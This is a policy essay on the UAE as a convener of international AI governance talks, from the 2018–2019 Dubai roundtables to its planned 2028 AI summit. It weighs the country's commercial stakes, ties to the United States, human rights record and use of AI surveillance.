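- **Safety:** make AI secure, and contribute to international standards on this as an Arab state.

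Few governments would object to any of these, so the five points on foreign policy are more informative. The UAE promises to join the international forums that shape standards, to support alliances for governing and securing AI, and to use AI for peace and stability. It also wants "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can verify that the tools meet ethical standards, and it supports international rules that would hold nations accountable for developing AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations".

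The last point is the closest the UAE comes to asking for binding international law on AI, and Al Olama's remarks on weapons two years later are consistent with it. It is also quite narrow, because the rule would apply to states and depend on intent, which is difficult to prove when the same software can defend a network or attack one. The government did not say which body would judge a case or what the penalty would be.

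The policy also fits awkwardly with the minister's view that only the uses of AI can be governed. A checkpoint inside a tool is a requirement on the technology, and a rule against developing certain tools would apply before anyone used them. The government may have wanted to keep more options than its minister's slogan allowed, or the officials who wrote the policy may not have thought the two needed to match.

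As evidence of its standing abroad, the government cited its membership of the UN advisory body, the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a loose circle of countries that support the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. It also cited meetings on AI and disinformation that it had led at the UN Security Council. It did not mention the roundtable, which was first held six years earlier.

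### The commercial side

The policy names G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and MGX, an investment fund, among the country's key players in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both. Talal AlKaissi, a G42 executive, was a delegate at the 2024 roundtable. The UAE therefore has a large financial interest in the outcome of the talks it convenes.

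The biggest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The companies announced it in May 2025 as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. The project depends on American chips, and since 2023 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced ones to the UAE. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

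This dependence gives the UAE a strong reason to stay close to Washington. In June 2026 it took part in the second summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed there to deepen their cooperation. The UAE also joined the 35 countries that signed a statement on the opportunities of AI, as 24.ae reported in *الإمارات تعزز حضورها في تحالفات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The UAE can still host talks on global rules, but pressing for rules that the United States opposed would be risky.

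The regional war in early 2026 exposed another weakness in the plan. That September, the chief executive of Salesforce, an American software company, told Al Olama on stage in San Francisco that the company had lost both of its UAE data centres on the first day of the war. Al Olama replied that data centres were now "more important than bridges", and that the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop promoting where they are (Stan 2026, *UAE minister*). This was a sharp change for a country that had spent years advertising itself as a place to build them. The same week, Amazon's cloud business said it could not restore one of its UAE zones, six months after the strikes.

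### From Dubai to Geneva and back

The UAE's formal roles have grown since 2024. In 2025 it co-chaired the AI Governance Dialogue of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. In February 2026 it signed its new cooperation agreement with the OECD at the Dubai summit.

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Al Olama spoke on behalf of the Emirati president and met the Secretary-General, António Guterres. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, and the UAE was one of many participants. *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) reports that Al Olama argued that access to technology and infrastructure should come first. Poorer countries have good reason to want this, and the UAE does too if it hopes to sell them computing power.

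The UAE will have more influence in the AI Summit series, as it is due to co-chair the next summit, in Geneva, and host the following one in 2028. Hosts have shaped this series considerably. Britain made the first summit about safety, France called its own the AI Action Summit, and India chose the name AI Impact Summit. The UAE can therefore expect to choose much of the agenda for a meeting of national leaders, which the 2018 and 2019 roundtable was not.

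Switzerland has set the dates of the Geneva AI summit as 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), and its government published a broad outline in August (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The ITU and other UN partners will co-host the summit, and its theme will be trustworthy, inclusive and human-centred AI (*Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, expects it to succeed despite a rather small budget (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

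The 2028 summit is less certain, mainly because of the war. Leaders and executives will want to know that they can fly to the UAE safely, and the country has always appealed as a host partly because it is known as a calm place in a troubled region. However, neither the Emirati nor the Swiss government appears to have announced any change of plan, and the UAE's other events are going ahead. In September 2026 the Dubai summit's organisers held their annual pre-summit meeting of partners, with more than 100 executives and other leading figures. They had also announced a dialogue for Latin America and the Caribbean, to be held that November under the patronage of the Dominican president, according to Emarat Al Youm's *القمة العالمية للحكومات تنظم "حوار أميركا اللاتينية والكاريبي 2026" في نوفمبر* (2026). If the region stays quiet, the UAE will probably host in 2028 as planned.

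## How have outsiders judged a governance forum hosted by the Emirati state?

Few outsiders have published judgements of the roundtable. Futurism covered the first edition, and a few guests wrote about the second. Human rights groups have often criticised the UAE, including for using international events to improve its image. That criticism is relevant to any forum the Emirati government hosts, but the groups don't appear to have commented on this one.

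### Futurism on the first edition

Futurism published two articles on the roundtable in February 2018, both more favourable to the event than to its results. One called it a "secretive meeting" of world leaders, though the writer was plainly pleased to be there. Futurism later added a disclaimer to the other, saying the event was held behind closed doors and all quotations from it were non-attributable. Futurism still named three of the people it quoted there: Al Olama, Hodes, and John Havens of the IEEE, which helped to organise the second edition. The other speakers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a doubt about regulation came from a philosopher or from someone at Amazon.

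Futurism reported that "solutions were elusive" and that the day ended with few clear answers. Its writer also complained of "plenty of talks, but no answers", but was describing AI governance initiatives in general. The guests were mostly positive. One thought the field was still small enough to get things right, since "we see the same faces at all these conferences". That is encouraging if the right people attend, but it also suggests a rather closed group.

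The liveliest dispute was about the post of AI minister, which the host had invented. One panellist said that other governments needed one, as Dubai had. Others thought this was a slippery slope, and asked whether a country should then have a minister of DNA too. They wanted more detailed and less grand solutions.

But their alternatives also drew objections. Some feared that paying companies to innovate faster would weaken government oversight, and others feared that complete open access to AI would help malicious users. The panel moved towards rewarding only certain work and giving open access to only certain things, which raised the question of who would choose. The writer concluded that the intuitive answer was an AI minister. This doesn't follow, because an existing ministry or regulator could make the same choices.

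Futurism may not have been a fully independent observer. The Dubai Future Foundation's undated web page *MOSTAQBAL* describes the foundation's Arabic science portal as a partnership with Futurism. The foundation is a Dubai government body, and Al Olama is its deputy managing director. Dubai Chronicle's *Dubai Museum of the Future Foundation launches ‘Mostaqbal Portal’* (2016) dates the portal's launch to March 2016 but does not mention Futurism. It is therefore unclear whether the partnership existed in February 2018 or involved any payment. If it existed by then, it might help explain why Futurism had exclusive access.

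### What guests took away from the second edition

Three guests who wrote about the 2019 edition thought it worthwhile. Marek Havrda of GoodAI called it a leading forum that had begun a "crucial dialogue". But much of his praise closely follows the organisers' briefing, including phrases about "culturally adaptable" norms and the betterment of all humanity. His own views are in the policy proposals, where he was more critical. For example, he thought education systems were so hard to change that it might take legal pressure, as with seat belts.

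Daniel Faggella, the chief executive of Emerj, thought the organisers had done an excellent job. He also thought that people in AI policy knew much more about the technology than they had a year or two earlier, and that policy experts were starting to take AGI seriously, though it was still a side issue. According to Emerj, he suspected that groups such as the IEEE and The Future Society, then on friendly terms, would fight once their recommendations began to influence regulation and one set of ideas looked likely to win. If he was right, they got along in Dubai partly because little was yet at stake.

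The format also limited what participants could achieve. Faggella describes dozens of tables spread over three or four sessions of about an hour each. That gave specialists enough time to meet and compare views, but not to agree on the wording of a rule.

Juárez Mojica, the Mexican telecoms commissioner, told his board that the trip to Dubai had put Mexico's view at the centre of the discussions and given him first-hand information that would be useful for a national AI strategy. He was assessing the whole trip, including the OECD meeting and the Dubai summit, so it is hard to say how much the roundtable contributed.

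None of the three was a neutral judge, since the organisers had invited them all and made Havrda a chair. Faggella also got two interviews for his podcast from the trip, and Juárez Mojica had to justify an official trip. Guests who thought the day was a waste of time had less reason to write about it. None of the three discussed the host's political system, but they were writing about AI for their own readers, so this doesn't show that anyone felt unable to.

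### Reputation and repression

Human Rights Watch, a New York advocacy group, made the most direct criticism of the UAE as a host in *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026). It wrote that the UAE has a long-term strategy to improve its reputation, partly by hosting global events, while trying to prevent scrutiny of its human rights record. The claim about reputation is hardly in dispute, since the government itself gave reputation as a reason for hosting AI conferences.

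Freedom House, an American organisation, rates the country "Not Free" in its annual survey, with 18 points out of 100 (*United Arab Emirates*, 2026). It gives the country zero out of four on each of two measures, independent media and the freedom of non-governmental organisations.

In March 2025 a court upheld the mass-trial convictions of 53 activists and dissidents, 43 of whom are serving life sentences. According to Human Rights Watch, the charges stemmed from peaceful activism, mainly founding an advocacy group in 2010, and most of the defendants had already served time on similar charges. Amnesty International's *United Arab Emirates* reports that the court upheld the convictions despite violations of the right to a fair trial.

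One of the 53 is Ahmed Mansoor, a blogger and human rights defender sentenced to 15 years. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, a separate assessment of internet freedom, reports that he has been detained since 2017, so he was in custody during both roundtables. He belongs to a Human Rights Watch advisory committee, so that organization is not a detached observer of his case, but the other groups report the same outcome. *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*, from the writers' association PEN International, is part of a campaign that was still running in November 2026.

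The Emirati president pardoned the Egyptian poet Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi in September 2026, Stockwood reported for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights in *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon* (2026). Lebanon had sent him to the UAE in January 2025 after he criticised the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi governments in a video. But by September 2026, Samuel Peter Oyay, a South Sudanese political commentator, had spent a year in an Emirati prison without charge, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026).

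The closest event to an AI forum that outsiders have criticized is the BRIDGE Summit, a media and technology event held in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. *The BRIDGE Summit and the Paradox of Digital Freedom in the UAE*, by the European human rights group ECDHR, calls it ironic that the summit promoted AI in the media while the host was using AI to watch people in public. It also links the government to Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone.

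Defenders of such events can answer that hosting brings scrutiny as well as prestige. The best example is COP28, the UN climate conference held in Dubai in late 2023, which exposed far more people to criticism of the UAE than a conference in Bonn would have. During the conference, the American news programme Democracy Now! interviewed a Human Rights Watch researcher about Emirati surveillance, pollution and the treatment of migrant workers.

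This reply is good for large, open events but much weaker for a closed meeting like the 2018 roundtable. The 2028 AI Summit should be more like COP28 in this respect. But the scrutiny around COP28 in 2023 does not seem to have changed how the government treats its critics, since the court upheld the mass-trial convictions about fifteen months later.

### Absent and guarded critics

A governance forum needs people who will say unwelcome things, which is risky in the UAE. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in March 2023 the organisers of an international climate and health summit there warned participants not to criticise the government or protest during their stay. There is no sign that the roundtable's organisers gave such a warning. But guests at any event in the country have reason to be careful because, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), the authorities monitor public places,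 internet activity and people's phones and computers.

Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known critics of state surveillance, could not have sent staff to either roundtable, even if the organisers had wanted them there. Democracy Now!'s *Climate Summit Host UAE Blasted by HRW for Migrant Worker Abuse* (2023) reports that COP28 was the first time in nine years that the UAE had let the group's representatives into the country, and both roundtables took place within those nine years.

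Dubai is also a prominent case of AI surveillance. Under the police project Oyoon, thousands of cameras send live video to a command centre, where software continuously scans it for faces. ECDHR's *The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* reports that this has led to hundreds of arrests for "suspicious" activities, although the criteria are secret.

The organisers' list of fourteen topics for 2019 included cybersecurity, courts and public trust, but not state surveillance. Juárez Mojica suggested using smart cameras to strengthen security and the rule of law in cities, and in his account he mentions no discussion of how a government might misuse them. This is only weak evidence that people held back, because the topic could have come up at another table and the organisers had listed privacy as a subject for further study. Still, police use of facial recognition was being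 debated at the time, and San Francisco banned it three months later.

On other subjects, the guests seem to have spoken fairly freely. Some made fun of the idea of an AI minister at an event the AI minister was hosting. The ban on attributing quotations probably helped, although it also prevents outsiders from checking how candid the guests were. Havrda thanked Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, for her part in his session, even though the UAE bans trade unions. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, chaired the session on AGI that Faggella attended. The roundtable therefore had room for critics of the AI industry, though it is much less likely to have included any critics of the Emirati state.

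Foreign experts who hold back in Dubai can speak out once they are home, but people who live under the Oyoon cameras cannot. Before COP28, Amnesty International's *Troubling Human Rights Record of the United Arab Emirates ahead of COP28* argued that a successful conference needed to hear from local as well as international activists. This applies at least as much to a forum on AI, because residents would know best how the host uses the technology.

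The UAE's defenders can point out that Western forums also exclude people. Travellers from many poorer countries struggle to get visas for Europe and North America, and can usually reach Dubai more easily. The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit have accepted that there is a problem. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that participants at a planning workshop gave particular priority to including people and companies from the Global South.

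The roundtable is not a strong example of this advantage. According to Futurism, the governments represented in 2018 included Italy, France, Estonia, Canada, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the UAE. Mexico was represented in 2019, but it was already an OECD member with a seat in the expert group. Participants at the education table did discuss countries that might be left out, and suggested that rich countries could pay for their access. The UAE's later events are better examples of access, such as the 2024 round table, which drew ministers from Africa and Latin America.

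### The host's stake in AI

The UAE invests heavily in AI, regulates it and uses it for policing, so it has reason to prefer rules that constrain companies lightly and the state even less. Academic work on its role as a host of AI talks seems to be scarce, but Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* examines the rules that Gulf governments have written for themselves. Their ethical frameworks superficially resemble the European Union's AI Act but exempt security uses in practice, and critics suspect many governments of "ethics-washing", or using talk of ethics to feign concern.

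The EU's AI Act also leaves out national security, but it restricts the police and bans most live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. A system like Oyoon would face legal limits in the EU that it does not appear to face in Dubai.

Derasat's *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates* takes a friendlier view. Ashraf Keshk, a researcher at the Bahraini think tank, thinks national charters such as the one the UAE issued in July 2024 could help countries agree on how to handle AI. The charter has twelve principles, including privacy, transparency and human oversight. Keshk also expects it to support the UAE's use of AI in the security and military sectors, which he means as praise but which is close to what worries the critics.

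Other hosts also have a commercial interest in AI. London is home to Google DeepMind, and President Macron used the 2025 Paris summit to promote about €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Nearly every country able to stage a major AI summit hopes to make money from the technology, so excluding hosts with a stake would leave very few candidates.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who would exclude the UAE simply for having investments, but it doesn't remove the difference in accountability. Journalists, opposition parties and courts can challenge the British or French government about its dealings with AI companies, and have often done so with other industries. In the UAE, the national security adviser chairs the leading AI company, and nobody in the country can safely campaign against this. The Emirati government could reduce the problem by publishing who pays for its forums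 and how it chooses the guests, which the roundtable's organisers did not do in their main public documents.

### Talk in place of rules

Futurism's complaint that talks were producing no answers now applies to many more meetings. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics, investors and civil society groups, criticises the AI Summit series for having no secretariat, governing framework or transparent way to choose hosts. The UAE's selection for 2028 illustrates the problem. The initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* states that the UAE has announced its roles in 2027 and 2028 but that these have "not been confirmed".

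Emirati media present the UAE's selection as host of the 2028 summit as settled. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carries a report from the state news agency, places the announcement at the New Delhi summit. According to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028*, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, made the announcement. If so, the UAE had at least the public support of the host before it in line. But because the summits have no secretariat, it is unclear who could confirm the choice in a way that would satisfy the Global Network Initiative. The Initiative objects to the procedure, so its objection would apply to any country chosen this way.

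The main defence of holding talks is that rival governments have to meet before they can agree on anything, and that the UAE is one of the places where they will. Russian officials met officials from France, Canada and Estonia at the first roundtable, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. The UAE has good relations with Washington, Beijing and Moscow, which is unusual for a country with a serious AI industry.

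The UAE has moved closer to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* describes the United States and China as competing in the Gulf, particularly over AI. The UAE joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in January 2026. That July, the US Commerce Department raised the country's export status, so Emirati AI companies may no longer need an individual licence for each purchase of American chips and servers. Keshk advises Gulf states to use the rivalry between outside powers to obtain technology, and the UAE has done so successfully. China may now reasonably doubt that the UAE is a neutral host.

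China might still attend in 2028 despite the UAE's ties to Washington. It attended the first AI Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and signed the declaration, although Britain is one of America's closest allies. China's willingness to discuss AI safety in Britain also weakens the claim that the world needs the UAE as neutral ground. That claim is stronger for Russia, whose officials would find it much harder to attend a summit in Britain or France than one in the Gulf.
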